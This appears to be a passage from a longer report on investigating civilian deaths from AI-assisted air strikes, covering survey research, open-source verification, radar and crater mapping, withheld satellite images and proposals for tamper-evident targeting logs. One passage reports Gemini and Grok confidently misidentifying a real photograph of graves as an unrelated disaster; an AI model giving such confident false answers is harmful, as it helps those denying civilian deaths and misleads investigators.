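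### Does precision make war too easy to accept?

Samuel Moyn, a historian and legal scholar at Yale, raises a more fundamental objection in *Humane* (2021). He argues that Americans put so much effort into making war less brutal that they neglected the question of whether to fight at all, and that a war that looks clean attracts less opposition and can go on indefinitely. On this view, scrutiny of individual strikes may even help a war continue, since each inquiry into a mistake implies that the rest of the campaign is acceptable.

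*Humanitized violence* (2019), by the sociologist Eric Bonds, makes a similar argument, according to a summary by Utrecht University. Bonds studied American strikes against Islamic State and concluded that precise weapons and the procedures around them had reinforced the logic of violence. Public debate turned to whether a strike was proportionate and whether the military had acknowledged its victims, and people asked less often whether the bombing would lead to more violence or what the alternatives were. Another essay in War on the Rocks, written from a very different standpoint, argues that precision has misled policymakers into expecting a clean war with little risk.

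In *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh (2013) used survey experiments to test part of this argument. The paper proposed that precision weapons make people think more about avoiding civilian harm, and so make them less tolerant when civilians die. The experiments supported this, and they are the most direct evidence that the public holds precise attacks to a higher standard.

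That finding does not refute Moyn, because people can start out more favourable to a precise war and then react more strongly to its mistakes. In an invented example, 50 per cent of voters support a campaign with unguided bombs and 60 per cent support one with guided bombs. A strike then kills 20 civilians. Support falls by 5 points if the bomb was unguided and by 12 if it was guided, which leaves 45 per cent backing the unguided campaign and 48 per cent backing the guided one.

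Earlier research found that drones increase support for fighting because they put no pilots at risk. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that studies may have overstated this effect. Leaders tend to choose drones for particular kinds of conflict, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a smaller or safer war than people who read about ground troops. That assumption could explain part of the difference in support. Experiments on precision could have the same problem if participants assume that a strike with a guided bomb is based on better intelligence.

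Beliefs about the attacker's state of mind matter too. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes six survey experiments by the researcher Roblin, two of them with nationally representative samples. Participants read about civilian deaths that were accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support for the use of force was highest when the deaths were accidental and lowest when they were intentional. Learning that the strike had succeeded militarily softened participants' reactions, but they still cared about the civilians.

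There is less evidence about weapons that use AI. In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh, who also ran the precision experiments, found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, and assigned some responsibility to its designers and programmers. It is mildly reassuring that people didn't simply blame the machine, but the weapons in the study chose their own targets. Most current systems recommend targets to an officer, whom people might judge more harshly than they would a distant programmer.

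Roblin's categories suggest a useful experiment on AI-assisted strikes. A single mistaken identification looks like an accident. But if an army knows that about one name in ten on its target list is wrong, as was reported of Lavender, it can foresee that some strikes will kill the wrong people, even if it cannot say which ones. Participants could read about the same strike with and without that error rate, and with either software or a human analyst making the mistake. If support fell sharply once people learned the rate, that would give armed forces a political reason to keep such figures secret and outsiders a good reason to ask for them.

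## What can outside observers establish about a strike?

Journalists and outside researchers can often work out who fired a weapon, what it was, where it landed and who died. They rely on open-source investigation, the study of a strike from public material such as videos, satellite images and weapon fragments. They have much more trouble establishing what the attacker believed about the target, how much harm it expected and what it hoped to gain, because most of that evidence is classified.

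### From a video to a place and time

Outside observers usually start with social media. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) describes how one reporter checked a video of the aftermath in Minab. The reporter ran screenshots through Google, Bing and Yandex image searches, which might have turned up older copies if the footage had been recycled from another war. The video had first appeared on 28 February, the day of the strike.

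A source had said that the school stood beside a naval base on Resalat Boulevard, so the reporter spent about half an hour comparing the trees and the building's outline with satellite images of that road. Two other investigators reached the same coordinates. Such agreement is good evidence when people work separately. These results were not entirely independent, because the reporter had seen someone else's match on Telegram before finishing, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

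Shadows give a rough check on the time of day:

tan(angle of the sun above the horizon) = height of an object ÷ length of its shadow

A three-metre wall casts a three-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. In Minab on 28 February, the sun is at that height at about 10.00 and 13.50, and the shadow's direction shows whether it is morning or afternoon. An error of two degrees in the morning angle shifts the estimate by about a quarter of an hour. Observers can therefore use shadows to detect that a video was filmed at a different time of day than claimed, but not to tell which of two explosions a minute apart came first.

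Investigators also need to save what they find before its owner or the platform deletes it. The *Yemen Methodology & Collection Protocol* from GLAN, a legal action group, assigns this job to a separate organisation, Yemeni Archive, so that the people who interpret a video don't also have custody of it.

### What the weapon reveals

Weapon fragments are easier to identify if the photograph shows their size. *Filming the Aftermath of Aerial Attacks* (2025), a guide for people at the scene, recommends putting a pen or ruler in the shot. The type of weapon identifies the attacker only if no other side has it. Tomahawk parts in Minab pointed to the United States, but parts of an American-made 2,000-pound bomb could have come from a US or an Israeli aircraft.

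The weapon also affects what investigators can infer about the target. Airwars' *Iran* includes a record of alleged US strikes on 1 September 2026 that killed five people at and around a wedding in Bandar-e Kuhestak. A telecommunications tower stood 110 to 130 metres from the celebration. Airwars found in a separate analysis, listed in its *Research*, that the PrSM, a new American missile, has a damage radius of at least 170 metres. Such a missile could hit the tower exactly and still harm the guests. A small bomb would have had to land much closer to harm them, which would suggest that the crew aimed at the house or that the bomb went astray.

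### How Airwars grades a report

Airwars' *Casualty Recording* gives the size of the group's archive as 12,550 incidents and 77,340 deaths in 12 conflicts. Its researchers search local media and social media every day, save the material, write up each incident and locate it as precisely as they can. Under Airwars' *Methodology*, they then give it one of six grades:

- **Confirmed:** a particular armed force has accepted responsibility.
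- **Fair:** two or more credible sources report the harm, and an armed force was confirmed or likely to have been active nearby that day.
- **Weak:** only one source reports it, though often with personal details of the victims and pictures.
- **Contested:** sources disagree about who was responsible.
- **Discounted:** the dead were combatants, another party was probably responsible, or no civilians were harmed.
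- **No civilian harm reported:** Airwars has recorded a strike, but nobody has alleged civilian casualties.

The grades describe the kind of evidence available, not the probability that a report is true. An armed force that never admits anything will have no "confirmed" incidents, however strong the evidence against it. A "weak" report may be accurate but come from a village where only one person posts. A "fair" report can be less secure than it sounds if both sources copied the same post. In one Gaza entry, which concerns five injured paramedics, Airwars lists the strike as a single-source claim but grades the harm as "fair". The two labels may refer to different parts of the event, but a user who looked only at the grade would not know that the strike was listed as a single-source claim.

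Airwars is stricter about location. If witnesses say that a bomb hit a school, researchers need an image showing the damage there before they can record the school as the exact location. Until then, they record it only as a nearby landmark, since the bomb may have fallen next door.

The Airwars archive contains mistakes. The English text of the wedding record puts Bandar-e Kuhestak in the inland province of Isfahan, while the Persian text correctly puts it in Hormozgan, on the coast. Airwars updates its entries when new information arrives.

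### A door-to-door survey in Iraq

Monitoring the internet misses deaths that nobody posted about. It is also a poor way to measure how often strikes kill civilians, because strikes that harm no one attract fewer reports. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) dealt with both problems by visiting every air strike site in three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul.

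The investigators searched street by street and used satellite images to find sites they had missed. They excluded buildings that ground fighting or revenge demolitions had destroyed. At each of the 103 remaining sites, they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of Islamic State, such as weapons and literature. They checked each reported death with local officials. Analysts at the US-led coalition's air base in Qatar then compared the sites with the coalition's strike log.

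| Sites | Number | Killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres of one | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| All sites, including strikes by Iraq's air force | 103 | about 1 in 5 | 75 |

The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. Khan and Gopal found a rate 31 times as high, or about one in five.

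The sample is small, but its rate is too far above the official rate for chance to explain the gap. For the 30 sites closest to a logged strike, the 95 per cent range is about 10 to 37 per cent, and even 10 per cent is about 15 times the official rate.

The ratio of 31 is affected by differences in what was counted. The official rate covers all of Iraq, including strikes on vehicles and positions in open country, whereas the survey covered only built-up areas, which probably makes the ratio too high. The coalition could also count dozens of bombs on one compound as a single strike, which may have the opposite effect. "One in five" is a poor guide to any particular town, because about one in three strikes killed civilians in Qaiyara (13 of 40), compared with roughly one in eight in Shura and Aden together. Khan also told Airwars that the coalition had not acknowledged any of the 75 deaths,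 a finding that does not depend on either strike rate.

The survey probably missed some deaths. It left out western Mosul and all strikes after December 2016, when the rules for approving them loosened. Gopal said that families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so nobody was there to report their children's deaths. He also thought the coalition had better informants in this region than in Anbar, further south. On the other hand, residents had good reason to deny that a neighbour had belonged to Islamic State. The searches of the rubble helped check such denials, as did more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had given for suspected Islamic State sites.

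In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target nearby. That finding is less certain than the count of the dead, because fighters and weapons move. They investigated one strike that killed five members of the al-Odeh family on the edge of Qaiyara, and months later they found the informant whose tip had led to it. He had seen a mortar under some trees and reported its position, but it was gone by the time the coalition acted. Without his account, the strike would have appeared to have had no target.

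The survey also exposed errors in the coalition's records. The coalition had published a video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water plant, yet analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit the plant, because the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres away. Another coalition video showed the destruction of the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, which the coalition called a car-bomb factory. After the reporters asked about it, the coalition took the video off YouTube and later removed its other strike videos, but the reporters had an archived copy.

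### Damage maps from radar

During a war, investigators can rarely walk from house to house. High-resolution satellite photographs are expensive. The Debrief reports an estimate of up to $511,000 for monitoring Gaza over several months. Radar images from the European satellite Sentinel-1 are free. The satellite sends microwaves to the ground and records the echo, which works at night and through cloud. When a building collapses, its echo usually changes.

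Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduces a damage map of Iran and the Gulf that applies a statistical test to each pixel. In simplified form, the test is:

t = (average echo after − average echo before) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the normal variation in the echo before and after the suspected damage, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. For example, a pixel's echo might be 3 decibels weaker in four later images than in 12 earlier ones. If the echo normally varies by 1 decibel, t is about −5.2, a strong sign of change, but if it normally varies by 3 decibels, t is about −1.7, which could easily be noise.

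Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, compared this test with their own machine-learning model, using damage that UN analysts had marked by hand. The 62 per cent in the table is calculated from their published scores.

| Method | Damaged places found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel test, as used by Bellingcat | 76% | 62% |
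| New model, standard threshold | 85% | 67% |
| New model, strict threshold | 47% | 90% |

These figures would be much worse in a country with little damage. The test had roughly two undamaged places for every damaged one. In Lebanon, the research group Conflict Ecology found only 2,154 damaged buildings among 2,489,231, according to Dezeen's *Conflict Ecology uses synthetic aperture radar to analyse building damage in Lebanon*. Even at the strict threshold, Dietrich's model wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of undamaged places. If it performed the same way in Lebanon, it would find about 1,000 of the damaged buildings and wrongly flag about 67,000 undamaged ones.

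Conflict Ecology must have a far lower rate of false alarms, since the rate would be under 0.09 per cent even if all its detections were wrong. Its method, described in its *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026), also compares the timing of the radar waves, which usually gives more accurate results than the strength of the echo alone.

The same problem affects the estimate by Dietrich and colleagues that the war damaged over 400,000 buildings in Ukraine in its first two years. That is 2.7 per cent of the country's buildings, the same as the false-alarm rate in their test. The test used the highest reading from nine neighbouring pixels, so single buildings may trigger fewer false alarms. The damage also clusters along the front line, which random errors would not do. The map is therefore a good guide to where the destruction was, but the number of damaged buildings is a rough estimate.

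Dietrich and colleagues recommend using their tool to decide where to look more closely. Oregon State University's *Shaping maps into narratives* describes how Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who heads Conflict Ecology, compare their radar results for Gaza with photographs from the ground. A radar map cannot show who destroyed a building or whether anyone was inside.

### Software that finds craters

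A 2,000-pound bomb can leave a crater up to 15 metres wide, large enough to see from space. *Are hospitals collateral damage?* (Kunichoff, Mills and colleagues, 2024) explains how two news organisations used AI to find such craters in Gaza. CNN and the company Synthetaic used software that groups similar patches of an image without labelled examples. They found more than 500 craters at least 12 metres wide in northern Gaza, and three people reviewed the results. The New York Times trained its software on pictures of craters, ran it three times on images of southern Gaza and removed the false detections by hand, which left 208 craters. Removing false detections does not recover craters that the software missed, so 208 is probably an undercount.

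Kunichoff and colleagues copied the craters from maps published by CNN and the Times and measured their distance from Gaza's 36 hospitals. They recorded 592 craters, missing at least 85 of CNN's and 31 of the Times's. Nine hospitals had a crater within 360 metres, the range at which fragments can kill, and 30 had one within 800 metres, the range at which the blast can damage buildings.

These distances are good evidence of danger to patients and staff. The paper also suggests that the bombing was indiscriminate, which is harder to establish from a map. If the craters had been scattered evenly across Gaza, up to about 4 per cent would have fallen within 360 metres of a hospital and up to about 20 per cent within 800 metres. The actual shares were 4.7 and 33 per cent. The second is clearly higher, but hospitals stand in crowded districts, where more bombs fell anyway. A comparison with other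 buildings in the same districts would show whether hospitals were at greater risk than their neighbours, but not what the crews were aiming at.

### Why proportionality is hard to judge from outside

Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected before the strike, but an investigator who finds ten bodies in a house knows only the outcome. The planners may have forecast ten deaths and gone ahead, or they may have watched the house for two days, seen only fighters and missed a family that arrived an hour before the bomb.

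The military advantage of a strike is even harder to assess, because armed forces seldom publish what they knew about a target or why it mattered. Outsiders usually can't tell whether software suggested the target either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that US Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes relied on AI.

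Official statements can provide some of the information that outside observers lack. Common Dreams reports that Amnesty International assessed three attacks using satellite images, 60 verified videos and public statements by American, Israeli and Iranian officials. Once a government gives a reason for a strike, investigators can check whether evidence from the site is consistent with it. If officials say they hit a missile store and the videos show no secondary explosions, their explanation is less likely, though still possible.

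Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a series of strikes than from one. If planners put the chance of finding a family of ten in each house at 10 per cent, they expect an average of one civilian death per strike, or about 50 over 50 strikes. If their forecasts were sound, the toll would exceed 100 in fewer than one in 100 such campaigns. A count of 300 would mean that the forecasts were badly wrong, whatever the truth about any single house. Armed forces rarely publish their forecasts, but investigators can apply the same test to a public promise, such as the former American rule in Somalia that required near certainty of no civilian casualties.

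### Closed territory and false images

Governments can make outside investigation harder by controlling who sees a site. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described Gaza in 2024 as effectively sealed off to international reporters, with persistent internet outages. Iran blocked most Western media in January 2026 and imposed a near-total communications blackout, according to *Blind Spots* (2026) in the Columbia Journalism Review. Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks.

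Journalists at the scene may also be killed. Issam Abdallah of Reuters died in an attack on Lebanon's southern border in 2023. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, told CJR that satellite images had helped identify the Israeli military vehicles that were probably responsible.

Poor access is one reason why counts differ. HRA, CIVIC and Airwars' *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026) gives at least 1,443 civilian deaths from US and Israeli strikes in Iran by 23 March. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) gives a lower civilian count over a longer period. Both counts are minimums, and the groups may have documented different victims or disagreed about which of the dead were civilians, since a name and a photograph are often not enough to tell. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* adds that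 when violent episodes come close together, as in Iran, investigators turn to the new one before they have finished documenting the last.

False material fills some of the gaps. Within a day of the Minab strike, supporters of Iran's former monarchy were sharing a photograph as proof that a failed Iranian missile had hit the school. The photograph showed snow-capped mountains, which Minab does not have, and came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away. The next day they circulated a screenshot in which the Revolutionary Guards appeared to confess. New Lines Magazine reports that a journalist traced the screenshot to a pro-monarchy Telegram channel.

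Genuine images can be discredited too. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* links to a report that two chatbots, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, wrongly identified a real photograph of the Minab graves as a picture of an unrelated disaster. A chatbot may judge a picture by its resemblance to others, and rows of fresh graves look much alike. Finding the earliest copy of a photograph and matching its background to a place is slower but produces evidence that others can check. A confident false answer from a chatbot helps anyone who wants to deny the deaths without faking a photograph.

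### The withheld satellite images

Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph most of the world's land about once a day, delayed and then withheld images during the 2026 Iran war. On 6 March it began a four-day delay covering the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it made the restriction indefinite, as Shakil reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026).

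Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images voluntarily. It backdated the hold to 8 March and said it would release some images case by case, including when release was in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor also restricted access but told CJR it had received no explicit request from the government. The hold was still in place on 11 May, when CJR published its account.

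American law allows the government to order such restrictions through the companies' licences, a power known as "shutter control", but it has never formally done so. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to attack allied forces and civilians. That is a good reason for a short delay, since a day-old photograph may show where aircraft are parked. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, thought a two-week delay would solve this problem and doubted an indefinite hold was needed. He suspected the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Neither he nor other critics had direct evidence of this, and the government agencies CJR approached declined to comment or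 did not reply. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, and Iran had other sources.

Investigators had obtained their images of the school in Minab in the first days of the war, before the restrictions began. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that delays mainly reduce investigators' certainty in the short term. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said of the school that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". The Pentagon has not published its own findings, which makes his position harder to accept.

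Reporters found substitutes, including free European images and French ones that cost a few hundred dollars each. The Washington Post used satellite pictures that Iran had released of damage to US bases. It compared them with older Planet images and European ones and found no sign of tampering. Its reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. Ten of these were visible in the older Planet images but not in Iran's, so even accurate pictures from a government at war gave an incomplete record.

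## Can anyone tell afterwards whether AI was used, and what it said?

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. A US missile hit a parked car a few metres from him and killed him. His brother Anmar told Airwars that it took the family two days to gather his remains.

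The strike was part of the American response to a drone attack that killed three people at a US base in Jordan. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) announced that it had used over 125 precision munitions against more than 85 targets. Later that month its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that algorithms from Project Maven had helped narrow the targets for more than 85 strikes that night. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called this the strongest confirmation yet that the US military used AI to identify targets it then attacked.

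The military acknowledged al-Rawi's death in stages, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). A report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. In January 2025 an Air Force general signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family. In July the Pentagon confirmed the death of one man. The family says it has received no compensation.

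When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, Central Command said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in choosing the target. It also said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

Both answers could be true, but then the first is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. If nobody recorded when analysts used AI, an investigator would find no indication of it even if software had suggested every target. The second answer is also odd, because Central Command's count for the whole night was the same "more than 85" targets. If Moore was right, AI helped with all or nearly all of them, very probably including the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi. But she may have been speaking loosely, since she said that Maven helped to find possible targets, not to verify them, and some of the 85 may have been on file for years.

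Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Central Command's answer implies it keeps no record of its targeting assessments. But the records could exist and not mention the software, or be in a system that the spokesperson could not search. The military could connect its missile to al-Rawi well enough to write to his family, but two years later it could not say how the target had got onto the list. Its investigators may never have asked. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology behind the choice of target.

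### Seven years to learn about Barisha

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, a strike hit a farm workers' van. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent, came toward us", but the survivor, Barakat, told NPR that his friends were driving him home by the shortest route. The military's 14-page review concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. NPR (2023) reports that the Pentagon doubted Barakat's account but never contacted him.

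Outsiders had no reason to ask about software until 2026, when Katrina Manson's book revealed that Maven had detected the vehicle. What appeared on the screen matters because a box marked "vehicle" would have been correct, while one marked as a threat would have been a judgement about the men inside. A low confidence score would have been a reason to look again. A Lawfare review of the book says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

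Such details rarely come out. Saul David, who reviewed the book for Literary Review, writes that Maven's records are exempt from release under the US Freedom of Information Act. Shabibi adds that the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Without a list of those strikes, his Somalia analysis could only compare the years before and after Maven arrived.

### A principle and a label

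In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, this means that relevant staff should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how people develop and use it, and that methods, data sources and design documents should be auditable. The principle is mainly about understanding the system, so a programme could satisfy it with good manuals and well-documented training data but still keep no record of what the software displayed before a particular strike.

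The Pentagon has been slow to put its principles into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an audit by the GAO, Congress's watchdog. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon's priorities have also changed. Its January 2026 AI strategy lists "responsible AI" among the "blockers" to be eliminated, according to Defense One (2026).

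The rules on autonomous weapons could also require record-keeping. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI, while a Senate amendment would write the 2023 version of the directive into law. The House committee's plan would extend the directive to software that only recommends targets. The plan calls for guidelines, which could include a requirement to log the software's recommendations.

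The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels its AI-generated products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Software fills in the label, which indicates whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said the label lets commanders assess a product's risks and ask further questions. The agency would not release the template.

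The label helps whoever reads the product, but an analyst who copies a building's position from it into a target folder may leave the label behind. An investigator needs to know which output affected which decision, and a note that AI "was used" would not show that. Whitworth has said that the agency wants to use AI "for everything, not just targeting". Once every target passes through Maven, the note would be the same on all of them.

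### What a strike record would hold

Most of the useful information would exist at some point while staff were preparing a strike. The hard part is saving it in one place, or at least with cross-references between systems.

| What to save | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Each data source and its date | Whether a recent photograph was paired with a description ten years old |
| Each model's name, version and settings | Whether engineers can rerun the same software |
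| The output and its confidence score | Whether the screen showed a "vehicle" or a "threat", and how certain the software was |
| Alternatives and warnings on the screen | Whether staff had another option or a reason to stop |
| Who opened the file, and for how long | Whether a review took 20 seconds or 20 minutes |
| Changes that people made | Whether someone lowered a cut-off score or dismissed a warning |
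| Who approved the strike, and why | Whom investigators should question |

For Minab, a record like this could settle whether Maven displayed the databases' warnings that their entries were old. It could also be used to test Israel's claim that an analyst examines every target independently. If a file was open for only 20 seconds, the record would rule out a ten-minute review, but a file left open for an hour may not have been read for that long.

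### A log that nobody can quietly change

Such a record is much less useful if the force under investigation can edit it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) addressed a related problem with enforcing a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones. A software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one, and inspectors could never prove that no such update existed. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after an attack that a person had ordered it.

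Under their scheme, the military would keep a record containing the video and data the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander. An international body would receive only a hash, a short code calculated from the record.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated code. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code as a given file.

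Gubrud and Altmann hash the record of each attack separately. A log that runs from the first sighting to the strike would also need to link its entries:

1. The software writes an entry for each event, such as a new photograph or an approval, and adds a secret random number.
2. It hashes the entry together with the previous entry's code, so that code of entry n = hash(entry n, random number, code of entry n − 1).
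3. Every few minutes, it sends the latest code to an outside body, which stores the code and the time.
4. After an incident, an inspector with security clearance receives the entries, recalculates the codes and compares the result with the stored code.

If someone alters entry 3 of 100, every code from the third to the hundredth changes, so the last one no longer matches the copy held by the outside body. That single copy is enough to reveal a change to any earlier entry. The outside body is needed because staff who held the only copy of the codes could rewrite an entry and recalculate the whole chain in seconds.

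Entries made since the last deposit are unprotected. With one deposit a day, staff would have up to 24 hours after a bad strike to alter the file. A deposit every minute would cut that to at most a minute and produce 525,600 codes a year, or about 17 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

Gubrud and Altmann would close the gap with a device they call a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. It would store the hash and the time as soon as the operator gives the order, and inspectors would collect the contents later. A second box on the drone would record the launch, so inspectors could check whether the drone fired before the order was given, in which case the order cannot have caused the shot.

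The secret random number prevents anyone from guessing a short entry from its hash. Such an entry may contain only a pair of coordinates. A city 10 kilometres square has 100 million one-metre squares, and without the random number an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes to see which one matched. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024), which updates the scheme, states that nobody can reconstruct the original information from a hash. This is true of a long video, but a short entry needs the random number as well.

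In Altmann's version, inspectors would ask for the original data once it no longer mattered to the fighting, probably within about a year. They could pick attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could. If a force had altered 1 per cent of its records, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered record. But if it had altered only one record out of 13,000, the chance would fall to 2.3 per cent. Inspectors would therefore need the right to demand the file on a particular strike when someone reports civilian deaths.

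### From drones to decision support

The glass-box scheme would need changes before it could work for software like Maven. It records the moments around an order to establish whether a human gave it, which nobody seriously doubts in the case of Minab. For Minab, that record would show officers attacking a building that their file described as military, but would leave out the analyst who had recognised a school in 2019 and the years in which nobody updated the entry. A log for decision support has to start when a site enters the database and continue across agencies.

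A cruise missile also destroys any recorder it carries. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their information to the control station before they hit, but says this part of the scheme still needs work.

A newer design comes from civilian law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to an identified person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. Software would check the system's actions against machine-readable legal rules as it acts. The paper's section on defence includes an "Accountable Officer" in the chain of command. Applied to targeting, the design could settle in advance who is responsible for a model's output, which a hash cannot do. It is still a proposal, and the paper lists a threat model and empirical validation among its open questions.

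### What the log would leave out

A matching hash is evidence that nobody has changed an entry since the deposit, but not that the entry was true. Even a perfect log of the Minab strike would have contained the wrong label, although investigators would have learned from it who entered the label and when.

A hash also cannot show that the log is complete. Officers can settle a question over the telephone, and an analyst can put a finding in a system that nobody logs. Counting the weapons is a partial remedy for missing files. If a campaign hits 13,000 targets, there should be 13,000 strike records, and the ground crews' loading sheets provide a separate count of the bombs. Investigators could use these counts to detect a deleted file, but they would not be able to detect a deleted conversation this way.

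Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove even who gave the command at the console. They suggest making each officer accountable for a physical key, and also using the video of the operator's hands, but an officer could still lend someone a key.

Explaining the model's output is even harder. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision about targets, whereas conventional planning involves many experts who check one another. An investigator can at least ask those experts about their reasoning, though they may misremember it or have reason to lie.

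With a good log, engineers could still rerun the saved model on the saved data, leaving out one source at a time. If a man's score as a suspected militant fell from 85 to 30 without his phone records, the score depended heavily on those records. Investigators would then have reason to find out who had been carrying the phone, although the test would not show that the dependence was reasonable. Language models are harder to test this way because the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Investigators could ask the model to explain its first answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer.

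Records of many strikes would allow another test, of whether the software's confidence scores were accurate. If the software was 90 per cent confident in each of 1,000 identifications, about 900 should have been right. If only 600 were, the scores were misleading officers. This test doesn't require knowing how the model works, but someone has to establish what was really at each site.

### Secrecy, caution and cost

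Armed forces have good reason to protect these records, because a strike file may reveal how sharp a satellite's pictures are or which neighbour is an informant. But the military keeps the file and sends out only the codes. An inspector sees the contents only after an incident, and needs a security clearance. The outside body could also be domestic, such as a court or an independent inspector general. The United States would probably accept that more readily than a treaty organisation, but foreign victims would have less reason to trust it.

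States sometimes show such material to outsiders, as Israel did when Mark Binskin examined the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy. The recording he was shown was missing audio. If the army had lodged a hash of the full recording that night, he could have checked whether he had all of it, and the hashes would not have matched.

The worry about defensive record-keeping is harder to answer. Officers who expect an investigation may write for the investigator, pasting the same justification into every file and voicing their doubts only in conversation. Analysts might protect themselves by flagging everything, which would make the important warnings hard to find. Automatic recording avoids some of this because the software saves what was on the screen, even if it makes someone look bad. Commanders could also promise not to punish people for honest mistakes that they report themselves. Even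 so, written reasons would probably become formulaic, so investigators should give more weight to automatically recorded data.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible for drones, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. Storage would be cheap for decision support too, because 13,000 targets at 10 gigabytes each would take up 130 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. The main expenses would be connecting systems that belong to different agencies and companies, and paying inspectors with security clearance to read the results. Altmann thinks the main obstacle is political will. He suggests that states could begin without a treaty by depositing their codes with an intermediary that both sides trust.

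### What the suppliers can see

A company that supplies AI to the military knows which version it delivered, how that version performed in tests and what faults it has found since. How much the company can see of what officers do with the software depends largely on where the software runs. If it runs on the company's own servers, the company can log each request. If it runs on a classified network, the government or another contractor may control the logs, and the company may see nothing unless it has cleared staff and permission to look.

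Claude ran alongside Palantir's platform, so evidence about a single strike could be split between two companies and several government agencies. After Minab, the description of Claude's part came from officials. Outsiders cannot tell whether Palantir had examined that day's logs before it said there was no evidence against its software. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its product will also struggle to enforce the bans in its contract.

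The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude, The Independent reports. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

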